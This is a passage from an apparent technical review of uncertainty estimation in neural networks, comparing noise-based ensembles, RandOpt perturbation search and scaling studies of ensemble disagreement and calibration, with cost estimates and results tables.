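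Logit noise adds no information to the logits. With two classes and a fixed σ, the share of votes depends only on the gap between the two logits, as confidence does after temperature scaling, so the two methods differ only in the curve that converts the gap into confidence. Suppose two answers have gaps of 6 and 12, and the noise in the gap has a standard deviation of 4. The vote shares are 0.933 and 0.999. A temperature of 3 gives confidences of 0.881 and 0.982, which rank the answers in the same order.

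The ECE comparison also favours the method because Tao and colleagues chose the noise strength and type that minimised ECE on validation data. The method's NLL was higher than that of the other methods, probably partly because it counts votes. A correct class that receives no votes gets a probability of zero, which makes the NLL infinite unless the program sets a minimum probability. Averaging the noisy probabilities instead avoids these zeros and gave a similar ECE on ImageNet with ResNet-50, 1.4% compared with 1.3% for votes.

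### The cost of one query

The following calculation is for a 7-billion-weight model stored at two bytes per weight, or 14 gigabytes. Its rank-8 adapter has 6 million weights and takes up 12 megabytes. The query is a 200-token question with a one-token answer, and a run needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight per token.

| | Temperature scaling | Perturbation ensemble, ten copies | LoRA ensemble, ten adapters |
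|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning runs | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Further preparation | Fit one number on labelled validation data | Search for σ | None |
| Storage beyond the base model | 12 MB and one number | 12 MB, the noise scale and ten seeds | 120 MB |
| Runs per query | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Operations per query | 2.8 trillion | 28 trillion | 28 trillion |

A perturbation ensemble takes less computation than a LoRA ensemble mainly because it needs less training. In the benchmark, one fine-tuning run typically took 5 to 20 minutes, so ten would take between 50 minutes and a little over three hours on one processor. The search for σ also takes some computation. The procedure described earlier would require 25,000 runs of the model for five steps on 500 questions with ten copies each. Shi and colleagues also tested eight values of σ in parallel and interpolated between the results, which can make the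 search faster.

For a heavily used model, answering queries soon takes more computation than training. If training on one example takes as much computation as three ordinary runs of the model, training nine additional adapters on 20,000 examples each takes as much as 540,000 runs. Either kind of ensemble needs nine more runs per query than temperature scaling, so its extra runs also reach 540,000 after 60,000 queries. Beyond that point, the number of runs per query affects total computation more than whether the copies came from noise or from separate training.

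Ten adapters take up less than 1% of the space of the base model, so storage is a minor concern. Samplawski and colleagues ran the samples one after another, so all the sampling methods had about the same peak memory use as a single adapter but took much longer. Laplace-LoRA was slower than ordinary LoRA even without repeated runs, and its memory use grew steeply with model size.

Processing the ten copies together in a batch shortens the wait because the processor reads the shared base weights from memory once instead of ten times. This helps most when memory reads limit its speed. The processor still has to do ten times the arithmetic, and it needs more memory for the intermediate results. Batching also helps less if the noise is in the full weight matrices, because the copies then have no weights in common.

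Adding noise only to the last layer avoids most of the repeated arithmetic. With a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the output matrix has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the model. For a one-token answer, the program has to repeat only the multiplication by this matrix at the final position. Nine repeats add about 2.4 billion operations to the original 2.8 trillion, less than 0.1%. For a long answer, nine repeats at every new token add about 17%.

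The benchmark software supports last-layer noise, which worked well in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, but Samplawski and colleagues left it outside the scope of their paper. Comparing last-layer noise directly with temperature scaling would be particularly useful because the two methods need nearly the same amount of computation for short answers.

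## Searching for better models by random perturbation

The perturbation ensembles described so far use every copy they draw. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) describes RandOpt, a method that instead tests thousands of perturbed copies on labelled questions and keeps only the best. The paper's results are the strongest evidence that perturbation becomes more useful as models grow.

### From 5,000 copies to 50

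RandOpt has four steps.

1. Make up to 5,000 copies of a pretrained model and add fresh noise to all the weights of each, with a σ of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Run every copy on the same 200 labelled questions and record its accuracy.
3. Keep the 50 copies with the highest scores.
4. For each new question, have all 50 copies write an answer, and return the most common one.

No step needs a gradient, and many processors can share the work because the copies don't depend on one another. On 200 processors, a search over 2,000 copies of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct took 3.2 minutes. Gan and Isola name PEP, by Mehrtash and colleagues, as the closest earlier method, but PEP doesn't select among its copies.

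### Solution density

Random search works only if good models are common near the pretrained weights. Gan and Isola define the solution density as the probability that a perturbed copy beats the original model by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[ s(w + σε) ≥ s(w) + m ]

Here s is the score on a task. If the original model scores 60% and 300 of 1,000 perturbed copies score at least 65%, the density for a margin of five points is 0.3.

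They measured the density for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, all at σ = 0.005. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The share that gained at least five points also rose steadily with size.

The rise from almost nothing to 64% and 60% could mean mainly that large models tolerate this much noise. If noise changed a few answers at random, for better or worse with equal probability, about half the copies would match or beat the original. The density for a five-point margin is better evidence of improvement, because tolerance alone would rarely produce gains of that size.

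Using one σ for all sizes also makes the smallest model look worse than it is. Chen and colleagues found no flat basin around the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, so noise with σ = 0.005 may break it. With RandOpt's smaller σ values, the same model improved from 39.9% to 54.1% on GSM8K, even though its measured density at σ = 0.005 was zero.

### Specialists or measurement noise

Gan and Isola also asked whether the same copies do well on every task. They scored 500 perturbed copies on seven tasks, ranked the copies on each task and calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of tasks. Their diversity measure, spectral discordance, is one minus the average correlation. It is 0 if all tasks rank the copies identically and 1 if the average correlation is zero. Spectral discordance rose with model size, which they interpret as a sign that the perturbed copies of large models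 are specialists, each good at some tasks and worse at others.

The difference in correlations between small and large models may have a less interesting explanation. In a small model, strong noise damages all abilities together, so the badly damaged copies rank low on every task and the correlations are high. In a large model that tolerates the noise, the copies may differ so little that chance determines much of their ranking on each task, which makes the correlations low. Testing the same copies on a second set of questions for each task would help distinguish specialization from chance, because real specialists would keep their ranks.

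Finding useful copies depends on pretraining as well as model size. In a small experiment, Gan and Isola trained a network to continue curves and then looked for perturbed copies that could continue a straight line. Without pretraining, they found none. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, some copies continued the line well. After pretraining on lines alone, the original network was already nearly perfect, so adding noise did not improve it. In the abstract of the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Gan and Isola accordingly describe useful copies as rare in "smaller or insufficiently trained models".

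### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, which use gradients to make rewarded answers more likely. They also tested evolution strategies, which repeatedly perturb the weights and move them towards the perturbations that scored best. The table gives the percentage accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. MBPP consists of short programming problems. In ROCStories, the model puts shuffled sentences in order, and in USPTO, it classifies chemical reactions.

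| Task | Original | PPO | GRPO | RandOpt | Evolution strategies with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 85.0 | 75.6 |
| GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| MATH-500 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 73.7 | 62.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.7 | 28.0 | 27.9 | 35.4 | 44.7 |
| MBPP | 65.9 | 67.7 | 70.8 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| ROCStories | 64.0 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| USPTO | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 43.0 | 46.3 |

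RandOpt beat PPO on six of the seven tasks and GRPO on five. But it used 50 answers per question, while PPO and GRPO used one. Gan and Isola acknowledge that this puts the reinforcement learning methods at a disadvantage. When PPO and GRPO also used voting over 50 answers, their accuracy on Countdown rose to about 79%, much closer to RandOpt's 85%.

The training comparison is also uneven. Gan and Isola set out to give every method the same amount of computation, but by their own formula, their listed settings give PPO only about half as much as RandOpt. Some of the reinforcement learning runs seem to have failed. With Llama-3.1-8B on Countdown, RandOpt raised accuracy from 10.8% to 63.6% and evolution strategies reached 60.3%, while PPO and GRPO stayed at about 10%.

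On Countdown, the gain from RandOpt was zero for a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights, small at 0.5 billion and large from about 1.5 billion. The relative gain shrank in still larger models because the original models were already good at the task.

### How much of the gain is formatting

A strict grader marks a correct number as wrong if the model writes it in the wrong place. Gan and Isola measured how much of RandOpt's gain with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K came from fixing such errors. RandOpt reached 86.7%. Of this, 19.0 points came from problems the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 from problems it had answered incorrectly. RandOpt lost 0.7 points on problems the original model had got right.

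About 61% of the improvement was therefore formatting. These figures imply that the original model scored about 56%, but its score in the main results is 79.8%. The grading in the main results must have been more lenient, so the 61% doesn't apply to them. The remaining 12.3 points also include the effect of voting, so they don't show that any single copy reasons better than the original. GRPO's gain was also largely formatting.

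### Noise in one block, or only in the logits

Dufour and colleagues reproduced the gains from RandOpt and then tested how much of the network needs to be perturbed. Perturbing all the weights raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score on Countdown from 66.6% to 90.8%. Perturbing any one block, meaning one attention layer and its feed-forward layer, recovered much of this gain. Within the first block, perturbing just one component recovered at least 85% of it.

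They then left all the weights unchanged. Each member of the ensemble adds its own fixed list of random numbers to the logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary:

zᵢ = z + σεᵢ

The member uses the same list at every position and for every question, and always chooses the token with the highest resulting score. For OLMo, σ was 2, so a bias one standard deviation above average multiplies a token's odds by e², or about 7. One member might favour "therefore" throughout and another avoid it. Selection and voting work as in RandOpt.

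On MATH-500, the original OLMo model scored 63.3%. With 1,000 copies searched for each ensemble, the weight-noise ensemble scored 74.7% and the logit-bias ensemble 81.3%, a difference of 20 questions on the 300-question test set. Searching 5,000 copies raised the weight-noise ensemble's score to 80.7%, two questions below the logit-bias ensemble's result with 1,000 copies.

Across four models, the logit bias did better than weight noise in 13 of 15 comparisons on mathematical reasoning and was within 0.6 points in the other two. Weight noise usually did better on programming, story ordering and chemistry. Dufour and colleagues also ran both methods with the original code and 5,000 copies each, and found no statistically significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. In the other six, the logit bias was clearly better on Countdown for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights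 and on GSM8K for the 1.5 billion model, while weight noise was clearly better on ROCStories for the same two models and on USPTO for OLMo.

The USPTO scores need a further check, because a model that always names the most common reaction class would score 31.9%. With the original code, both methods scored exactly 31.9% for all three Qwen2.5 models, so they had probably found copies that always gave the same answer.

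The success of the logit bias fits the linear approximation described earlier, in which small weight noise acts mainly by shifting the logits. If weight noise also created new kinds of expertise, adding it to the logit noise should have helped, but in nine of twelve combinations, using both did no better than using the more effective one alone.

### Plain sampling with a vote

An even simpler baseline uses neither the fixed noise nor the selection. The original model writes 50 answers at a temperature of 0.7, and the program returns the most common one. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of this baseline and the two searches, using the original code. The 7-billion-weight model is OLMo, and the others are Qwen2.5 models.

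| Task and weights (billions) | Original | Sampling and vote | Weight noise | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 0.5 | 0.3 | 7.2 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| Countdown, 1.5 | 12.5 | 24.9 | 33.2 | 40.4 |
| Countdown, 3 | 13.7 | 56.1 | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| Countdown, 7 | 66.6 | 92.0 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| GSM8K, 0.5 | 44.3 | 57.7 | 55.3 | 54.4 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 | 60.4 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
| GSM8K, 3 | 81.0 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 87.6 |
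| GSM8K, 7 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.6 | 90.0 |
| MATH-500, 0.5 | 29.0 | 43.0 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| MATH-500, 1.5 | 47.3 | 59.3 | 57.3 | 57.0 |
| MATH-500, 3 | 58.7 | 70.7 | 68.7 | 69.7 |
| MATH-500, 7 | 51.0 | 67.3 | 70.0 | 72.7 |

Plain sampling, which used no labelled questions, beat weight noise on GSM8K and MATH-500 for all three Qwen2.5 models. In the separate MATH-500 comparison above, OLMo scored 77.7% with plain sampling, between its scores using weight noise with 1,000 and 5,000 copies.

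Gan and Isola had reported that voting gave OLMo only 66.8% on Countdown, where Dufour and colleagues measured 92.0%. The cause is unclear, but Gan and Isola may have set the temperature too low, which would make the 50 answers nearly identical and voting useless. The difference matters because they used their weak voting results to argue that RandOpt finds something ordinary sampling can't.

These figures give mixed evidence on the effect of model size. As models got larger, weight noise went from slightly behind plain sampling to slightly ahead on GSM8K and MATH-500, but from clearly ahead to slightly behind on Countdown. Most of the differences on GSM8K and MATH-500 are only a few points, and the largest model comes from a different family than the next largest.

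### What noise, selection and voting each add

A rough comparison suggests that voting accounts for nearly all of OLMo's gain on Countdown. On 200 held-out questions, the original model scored 67.7%, random noisy copies averaged 69.4% and copies from the selected 50 averaged 69.7%. Noise therefore added 1.7 points on average, and selection added another 0.3. When the selected copies voted, they scored about 91% on the full test set.

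Voting improves accuracy only if the copies make different mistakes. If 50 copies all failed on the same 30% of the questions, their majority vote would still score 70%, but if each copy failed on 30% independently, the majority would almost always be right. Noise therefore helps mainly by making the copies' answers vary, which random sampling also does.

Selection has a weak effect partly because chance inflates the best copy's score. The best copy beat the original by 11 points on the 200 questions used for selection but by only 2.4 on held-out questions. If 5,000 equally good copies had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be about 11 points above the average.

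Selection helps more when most answers are wrong and a vote would often return a wrong one. In the table, both searches did much better than plain sampling on Countdown with a 1.5-billion-weight model, partly because of the sampling temperature. In a separate test, sampling at a temperature of 0.12 reached 34.3%, and weight noise reached 37.4%.

Selection also requires fixed noise. If a program draws fresh noise for every token, it can't reuse a lucky draw on the next question, so good results on the labelled set don't predict later ones. Fixed weight noise and fixed logit biases can both be reused. But a fixed logit bias always pushes the choice between two tokens in the same direction, which is a disadvantage when the right answer requires choosing first one and then the other.

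Dufour and colleagues looked for signs that the selected copies came from one region of good models. The selected copies' directions were no more alike than those of random copies. They also averaged the weights of the selected copies into one model, which scored 68.4% on Countdown and 62.0% on MATH-500, close to the original's scores. This result is weak evidence against a shared region, because averaging 50 independent draws leaves only about 14% of the noise, but it does show that the selected copies had no strong improvement in common.

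They also tested image classifiers built on DINOv3, a pretrained image model with 6.7 billion weights, on data that differed from the training data. On satellite photographs from unfamiliar regions, weight noise raised accuracy in the worst region by 1.0 point and logit noise by 6.2 points. A simple correction for how often each class occurs raised it by 3.7 points without random noise. Most of the benefit therefore came from adjusting the balance between classes. These results don't rule out useful structure around the weights of larger language models, since the language experiments stopped at 7 billion weights.

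### The region-width account

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer an explanation of why random perturbations sometimes find better models. They trained "shift adapters", which add a fixed list of numbers to each layer's output, whatever the input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, these reached an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% without adaptation. If a constant shift is enough to bring out an ability, random noise might sometimes supply a suitable shift by chance, and should do so more often if many different shifts work.

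Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters for nine behaviours, such as answering in French, using bullet points or copying the input. To measure how many shifts produce each behaviour, they varied the length and direction of the trained shift and recorded the share of variants that kept at least half of its gain. They used this share as the width of the region in which the behaviour appears.

Next, they drew 300 perturbed models at each of several noise strengths, kept the 20 that scored best on 32 questions and retested them on 64 others. A model counted as an expert if it wrote fluently and beat the original by at least 10 percentage points on the retest. Behaviours with wider regions tended to have more experts (rank correlation 0.43 over 72 combinations of model and behaviour). The search found no experts in the narrowest quarter of regions and at least one expert in 17% of the widest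 quarter.

The correlation is modest and rests on few successes, since only 12 of the 72 combinations had any expert. Those 72 come from the eight models in which the search found at least one expert, and over all 18 models the correlation falls to 0.27. The trained shift also produced behaviours with wider regions more strongly, so some behaviours may be easier to bring out by any means.

Gröger and colleagues also searched for experts on GSM8K, where the share of experts among the 20 retested models didn't rise steadily with size. It was 0.87 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.25 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.12 for Qwen3.6-27B. They set the noise for each model by how far it moved the internal states, which avoids the problem of a fixed σ. But a model that already solves over 90% of the problems can't gain ten points, which may explain the low figure for the largest model.

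The GSM8K experts partly resembled trained models. Of the held-out problems that an expert newly solved, the trained shift adapter solved 1.36 times as many as chance would predict. Shift adapters trained on the experts' answers achieved 48% of the experts' improvement. This supports the idea of a constant push but leaves about half the improvement unexplained.

### The full cost

A search with 5,000 copies and 200 questions generates one million answers. For a 7-billion-weight model and answers of 300 tokens, this takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Each new question then needs 50 answers instead of one. After about 20,000 questions, the 49 extra answers per question have taken more computation than the search.

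Weight noise is also awkward to run. Fifty full copies of such a model take up 700 gigabytes, and a program that instead rebuilds each copy from its seed has to change all the weights every time it switches copies. By comparison, fifty logit biases for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens take up about 10 megabytes, and all the members can share one set of weights. Plain sampling also uses a single set of weights, and it needs no search or labelled questions.

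Gan and Isola reduce the computation needed per question through distillation, which trains one model on answers written by the selected copies. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, the distilled model scored 84.3%, compared with 79.8% for the original model and 87.1% for the selected copies voting together. Distillation added about 2% to the computation used in the search. *Iterative RandOpt*, a later MIT project, uses the distilled model as the starting point for another search. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) explores a more directed search for one good copy, which would also need to generate only one answer per question.

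### Why better accuracy doesn't imply better calibration

RandOpt discards 99% of its copies, so the success of the selected copies is not evidence that averaging all of them would give better probabilities. A model could have enough good neighbours for a search to find even if its average neighbour is worse than the original.

The searches also optimise and measure the accuracy of a vote. Weak noise can turn a model's slight preference into a nearly unanimous vote, so the vote can be more overconfident than the original model even when it is more accurate.

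Solution density can rise while the copies disagree less, as studies of larger models suggest. Suppose a small model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, and noise makes it lose 120 correct answers and gain 60. A large model answers 900 correctly, loses 8 and gains 14. Only the large model's copy is better than its original, so only that copy counts towards solution density. But noise changed whether the answer was right on 180 questions for the small model and only 22 for the large one, so comparing the large model's copies is much less useful for finding answers that might be wrong.

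## Measurements across model sizes and the explanations for shrinking gains

In most measurements, different versions of a large network disagree less than versions of a small one, although the trend depends on how researchers produce the versions. In theory, separately trained large networks should disagree more than small ones, because more weights allow more ways of fitting the same training data and so should leave more uncertainty about what to predict. Nearly all of the evidence comes from deep ensembles and dropout, not from adding random noise to a finished model.

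### Early reports of a collapse

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten small, fully connected networks to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They varied network width and the number of training images, and measured disagreement by the mutual information I. They also ran single networks 30 times each with dropout left on.

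On the digits, wider networks disagreed less for any given training set. On the photographs, theory predicts the most disagreement for wide networks trained on few images, but Fellaji and Pennerath found very little in that case and call this a "hole". The wide networks were at least as accurate as the narrow ones, so the low disagreement wasn't because they had stopped working.

In the hole, disagreement was a misleading signal of unfamiliar images. When networks trained on photographs were tested on house numbers, those in the hole disagreed less about the house numbers than about familiar photographs, so the AUROC for telling the two apart fell below 0.5. Wide networks trained on many images still detected the house numbers well. The AUROC also fell below 0.5 for small networks trained on many images, which the hole can't explain.

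Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposed averaging as a cause. Averaging M independent predictions reduces their standard deviation by a factor of √M. If the probabilities from individual networks have a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard deviation is 0.10 for averages over groups of four and 0.05 for averages over groups of 16. The individual networks disagree as much as before, but comparing the group averages reveals less of that disagreement. Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. As he combined them into larger groups, disagreement between the groups about images of house numbers fell sharply, and detection of these unfamiliar images slowly got worse.

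Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network already averages over many internal units, so it behaves like a group of smaller networks. He calls this implicit ensembling, and reports that splitting large models into varied sub-models restores some of the lost disagreement. In his tests on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less at about the same accuracy, as the hypothesis predicts. But their disagreement became slightly more useful for detecting pictures of clothing. The detection score, AUROC, depends only on how inputs rank by disagreement, so disagreement can shrink a lot without lowering the score. Kirsch acknowledges that other explanations could fit his results.

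### The kind of noise affects the trend

In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) looked for power laws, in which a quantity is proportional to a fixed power of model or dataset size. Most of their experiments varied the amount of training data, but three varied model size.

In image transformers with dropout, disagreement fell slowly as the models grew, with exponents between 0 and −0.2. In four ResNets (an older type of image classifier) with 12 to 60 million weights, disagreement did not grow with size under dropout, but it did under IVON, the optimiser that learns how much noise each weight can tolerate.

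The IVON result comes from weight noise and contradicts the claim that disagreement always shrinks with size. Rosso and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary. It covers only a fivefold range of sizes, and the two groups of networks also differed in optimiser and length of training. The team attributes the fall in transformers to smoother internal representations in larger models, and the lack of a rise in ResNets under dropout to the limitations of dropout.

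The effect of more data on disagreement also depended on training choices. Disagreement usually fell, but it rose when Rosso and colleagues combined dropout with sharpness-aware minimisation. When they fine-tuned the language model Phi-2 and applied Laplace-LoRA, disagreement did not change with the amount of fine-tuning data. They suggest that pretraining had used so much text that a small additional dataset made little difference.

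### Visible and invisible uncertainty

A low level of disagreement can mean that the members of an ensemble are all nearly right or that they all make the same mistake. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, separate the two cases by comparing losses. Let E be the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the average member's loss has two parts:

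average member loss − E = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − E)

The first part is the loss that combining the members removes. It is zero if they all agree, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call it the visible part. The second part is the loss that remains, including the errors that all members share. Measures of disagreement cannot detect this part. For calibrated models, the two parts add up to the epistemic uncertainty.

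The study mainly combines members by averaging their logits. The visible part then depends only on the predictions, not on which token comes next. For example, suppose two models give option A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, while its true probability is 0.3. Using natural logarithms, the members' average loss is 1.219, the ensemble's loss is 1.152 and the irreducible loss is 0.611. The visible part is therefore 0.067 and the invisible part 0.541. Both models give A far too high a probability, and their disagreement accounts for only 11% of the reducible loss.

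The mutual information for the same two predictions is 0.063, nearly the same as the visible part. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found similar trends with size for both measures, and also when they averaged probabilities instead of logits. They multiplied the measured disagreement by S/(S − 1), where S is the number of ensemble members, so that ensembles with different numbers of members could be compared.

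### Disagreement falls slowly with size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured 72 ensembles of public language models on web text collected in August 2026, most of it probably too recent to be in the models' training data. The cleanest comparisons use three families, Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi, whose developers trained the same design several times from different random seeds. For Qwen, the researchers paired models of similar size from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 generations, so the two models in each pair also differ in training data and methods. They also trained their own family of small models, which predict text one byte at a time.

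In each family, disagreement approximately followed a power law in the number of weights N:

disagreement ≈ c × N^(−γ)

The constant c is different for each family. The next table gives γ, along with α, the corresponding exponent for the invisible part.

| Family | Weights | γ (visible) | α (invisible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 to 405 million | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 76 million to 1.3 billion | 0.16 | 0.24 |
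| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 pairs | 0.5 to 15 billion | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Delphi | 0.4 to 10 billion | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Byte-level models | 0.9 to 170 million | 0.08 | 0.17 |

With γ = 0.12, a model with 100 times as many weights has about 58% as much disagreement (100^(−0.12)). The figure is 40% with γ = 0.20 and 69% with γ = 0.08. The exponents are somewhat uncertain. Pythia's γ falls to 0.14 if the fit includes two smaller models, and the byte-level models' γ rises to 0.12 on text like their training data.

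This decline is too gradual to call a collapse, and it varies with the difficulty of the text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens by how hard they were for another model to predict. In the Pythia ensembles, disagreement fell quickly on easy tokens and slowly on hard ones, so hard tokens accounted for a growing share of the remaining disagreement.

Some of the trend may come from the amount of training data, since the largest Delphi models were trained on about 130 times as many tokens as the smallest. The byte-level models allow a cleaner test, and their disagreement hardly changed with more data after an initial phase of training.

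### Models that share part of their training

Training several models from scratch requires a lot of computation, and a cheaper way to make an ensemble is to train one model part of the way and then continue it several times with the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on their byte-level models. If the members share a fraction b/T of their training, the share of disagreement they lose, compared with fully separate models, is roughly

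share lost ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Disagreement between models falls by 34% when they share the first eighth of their training and by 63% when they share half. Extrapolating the formula to models that share 90% gives a drop of 82%.

LoRA adapters disagreed even less. The researchers took a model that had completed 62.5% of its training and trained pairs of adapters on the remaining data. These pairs disagreed a quarter to half as much as pairs of models with all their weights trained from the same point. Those fully trained pairs had already lost about 70% of the disagreement between separately trained models, so the adapters kept only around 8% to 15% of it. Adapters with a much higher rank disagreed more, but still less than half as much as the models with all their weights trained.

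### What this implies for noise around one model

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not measure perturbation ensembles, whose members share all of their training. The branching formula doesn't extend to that case, because at b/T = 1 it gives a loss of 86%, even though identical models don't disagree at all. Perturbed copies disagree only because of the added noise, and an experimenter can increase the disagreement by raising σ.

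More disagreement doesn't necessarily make an ensemble better. The team rewarded late-branching models for disagreeing during training. Disagreement rose to 2.3 to 2.7 times its previous level, but the members' average loss also rose, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit. Weight noise involves a similar trade-off. Separately trained models of one design are all about equally good, so an ensemble of them improves on any single member by roughly the whole visible part. Perturbed copies are usually worse than the trained model, so combining them helps only if the benefit exceeds this damage.

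The branching experiments also give evidence against the idea that local methods lose the most as models grow. In this experiment, γ was 0.13 for separately trained byte-level models but only 0.04 for models that branched after 62.5% of training. With the lower value, a hundredfold increase in size would leave 84% of the disagreement. The late-branching models disagreed 25% as much as separately trained models at 2.7 million weights and 38% as much at 170 million. These figures come from one parent model at each size, and all the models are tiny by current standards.

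### The visible share grows

In every family in the table, the invisible part falls faster than the visible part as models grow. For the Qwen pairs, a hundredfold increase in size would reduce the visible part to 58% of its original value and the invisible part to 28%. Disagreement therefore accounts for a larger share of the reducible loss in larger models, although the loss itself is smaller. In the Delphi family, disagreement's share was an estimated 9.3% at 0.4 billion weights and 14.4% at 9.7 billion. Extrapolated to a trillion weights, the fitted curves give shares of 13% to 33%, depending on the family.

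These percentages depend on the irreducible loss E, which nobody can measure directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that it lies between 0.26 and 0.33 nats per byte (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). The upper limit is the loss of the best model they tested, since E can't be higher than a loss that a model has already reached. In the public families, the visible share would stop growing if E were below a threshold of 0.14 to 0.20. The estimates of γ don't depend on E.

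As a check, the researchers used a stronger model's predictions in place of the unknown true probabilities. The visible share again rose overall with size in all five families. They also tested whether disagreement could predict, at each position in the text, how far the members' predictions were from the stronger model's. For the largest ensemble in each public family, the table compares the share of variance (R²) explained by disagreement with the share explained by a single model's entropy.

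| Family | Entropy of one model | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| DataDecide | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Qwen | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Delphi | 0.12 | 0.35 |

Disagreement was a better predictor than entropy in these larger models, while entropy was better at every size in the small byte-level models. The stronger model is only a stand-in for the truth, and it may make some of the same errors as the ensembles, especially when it comes from the same family, as it does for Qwen. Still, these results are evidence against the view that disagreement becomes useless in large models.

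### An ensemble or one larger model

A developer could spend the computation for an ensemble on one larger model instead. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues argued that the larger model can provide the same benefits. They trained ensembles of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on familiar and shifted images.

Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones, but each member was also less certain about the shifted images. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images with the same average single-model uncertainty, the disagreement was nearly identical. This suggests that the extra disagreement reflected the members' own uncertainty rather than a separate ability to detect unfamiliar data. The images that gained most from an ensemble also tended to gain most from a larger network.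 On shifted data, ensembles did about as well as expected of single models that matched them on familiar data. The team reported similar results for dropout and two other methods that imitate an ensemble within one network.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues present their results as partly opposed to this argument. An ensemble has the lower loss if its visible part exceeds the improvement from using a larger model. Because γ is smaller than the exponent for the loss, the benefit of a larger model shrinks faster than the benefit of combining members, so beyond some size the ensemble should do better.

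In one direct comparison, a pair of DataDecide models with 371 million weights each had a loss of 0.5594. A single model with 759 million weights, trained on the same amount of data as each model in the pair, had a loss of 0.5650. A model with 598 million weights, trained on more data and with about as much computation as the pair, also had a loss of 0.5594. None of these models had finished its planned training, which makes the comparison less exact.

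Most of the ensembles still had a higher loss on ordinary text than a single model with the same budget. The estimated size at which a pair would match the single model is between 20 and 750 billion weights per member for DataDecide with equal training computation, and at least 2.9 trillion for Pythia with equal weights and data. This crossover came at smaller sizes on specialised text, such as chess games and chemical formulas, where many ensembles already beat the single models.

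Abe and colleagues' conclusion holds for most of the models in both studies, but the newer study gives reasons it could fail at larger sizes. Neither result shows that weight noise is competitive, because the crossover estimates assume as much disagreement as there is between separately trained models.

### Large base models are already calibrated

Falling disagreement is one of several possible reasons weight noise might help large models less. Another is that large models have little overconfidence left to correct. If so, calibration error and the gain from noise should both fall as models get larger.

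Base models, which have had only pretraining, are well calibrated when they predict the next token of web text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found an ECE between 0.4% and 1.6% for 23 Pythia and Qwen models with 14 million to 72 billion weights. Across 45 base models, even flexible corrections of the predicted probabilities reduced the loss by less than 0.34%.

But the small models were well calibrated too. The 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model had an ECE about 0.8 points lower than the 0.5-billion model, and the 14- and 72-billion models did not clearly differ. In the Pythia family, correcting the probability of the top token helped the largest model most, but lowered its loss by only 0.04%. Good calibration can therefore explain why softer probabilities would bring little benefit to base models of any size, but not why the benefit would decline with size.

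A calibrated model can still lack information. Combining eight separately trained Pythia models with 405 million weights each lowered the loss from 0.588 to 0.562 (4.4%), while the best calibration correction of a single model of that size lowered it by about 0.1%. Most of the ensemble's gain therefore came from better predictions rather than better calibration.

Mattei and Loureiro noted that reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning make calibration worse. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, even the 14-billion-weight model was so overconfident after small-scale fine-tuning that applying a single temperature halved its NLL. Post-training may therefore bring back the overconfidence that noise can correct. If so, calibration could explain the shrinking gains only if post-training worsened it less in larger models. Testing this requires base and post-trained versions of several model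 sizes from one family, scored on the same questions. If the gain from noise still shrank with model size after each single model and each ensemble had received its own temperature, improved calibration could not be the main cause.

### Tasks leave little headroom

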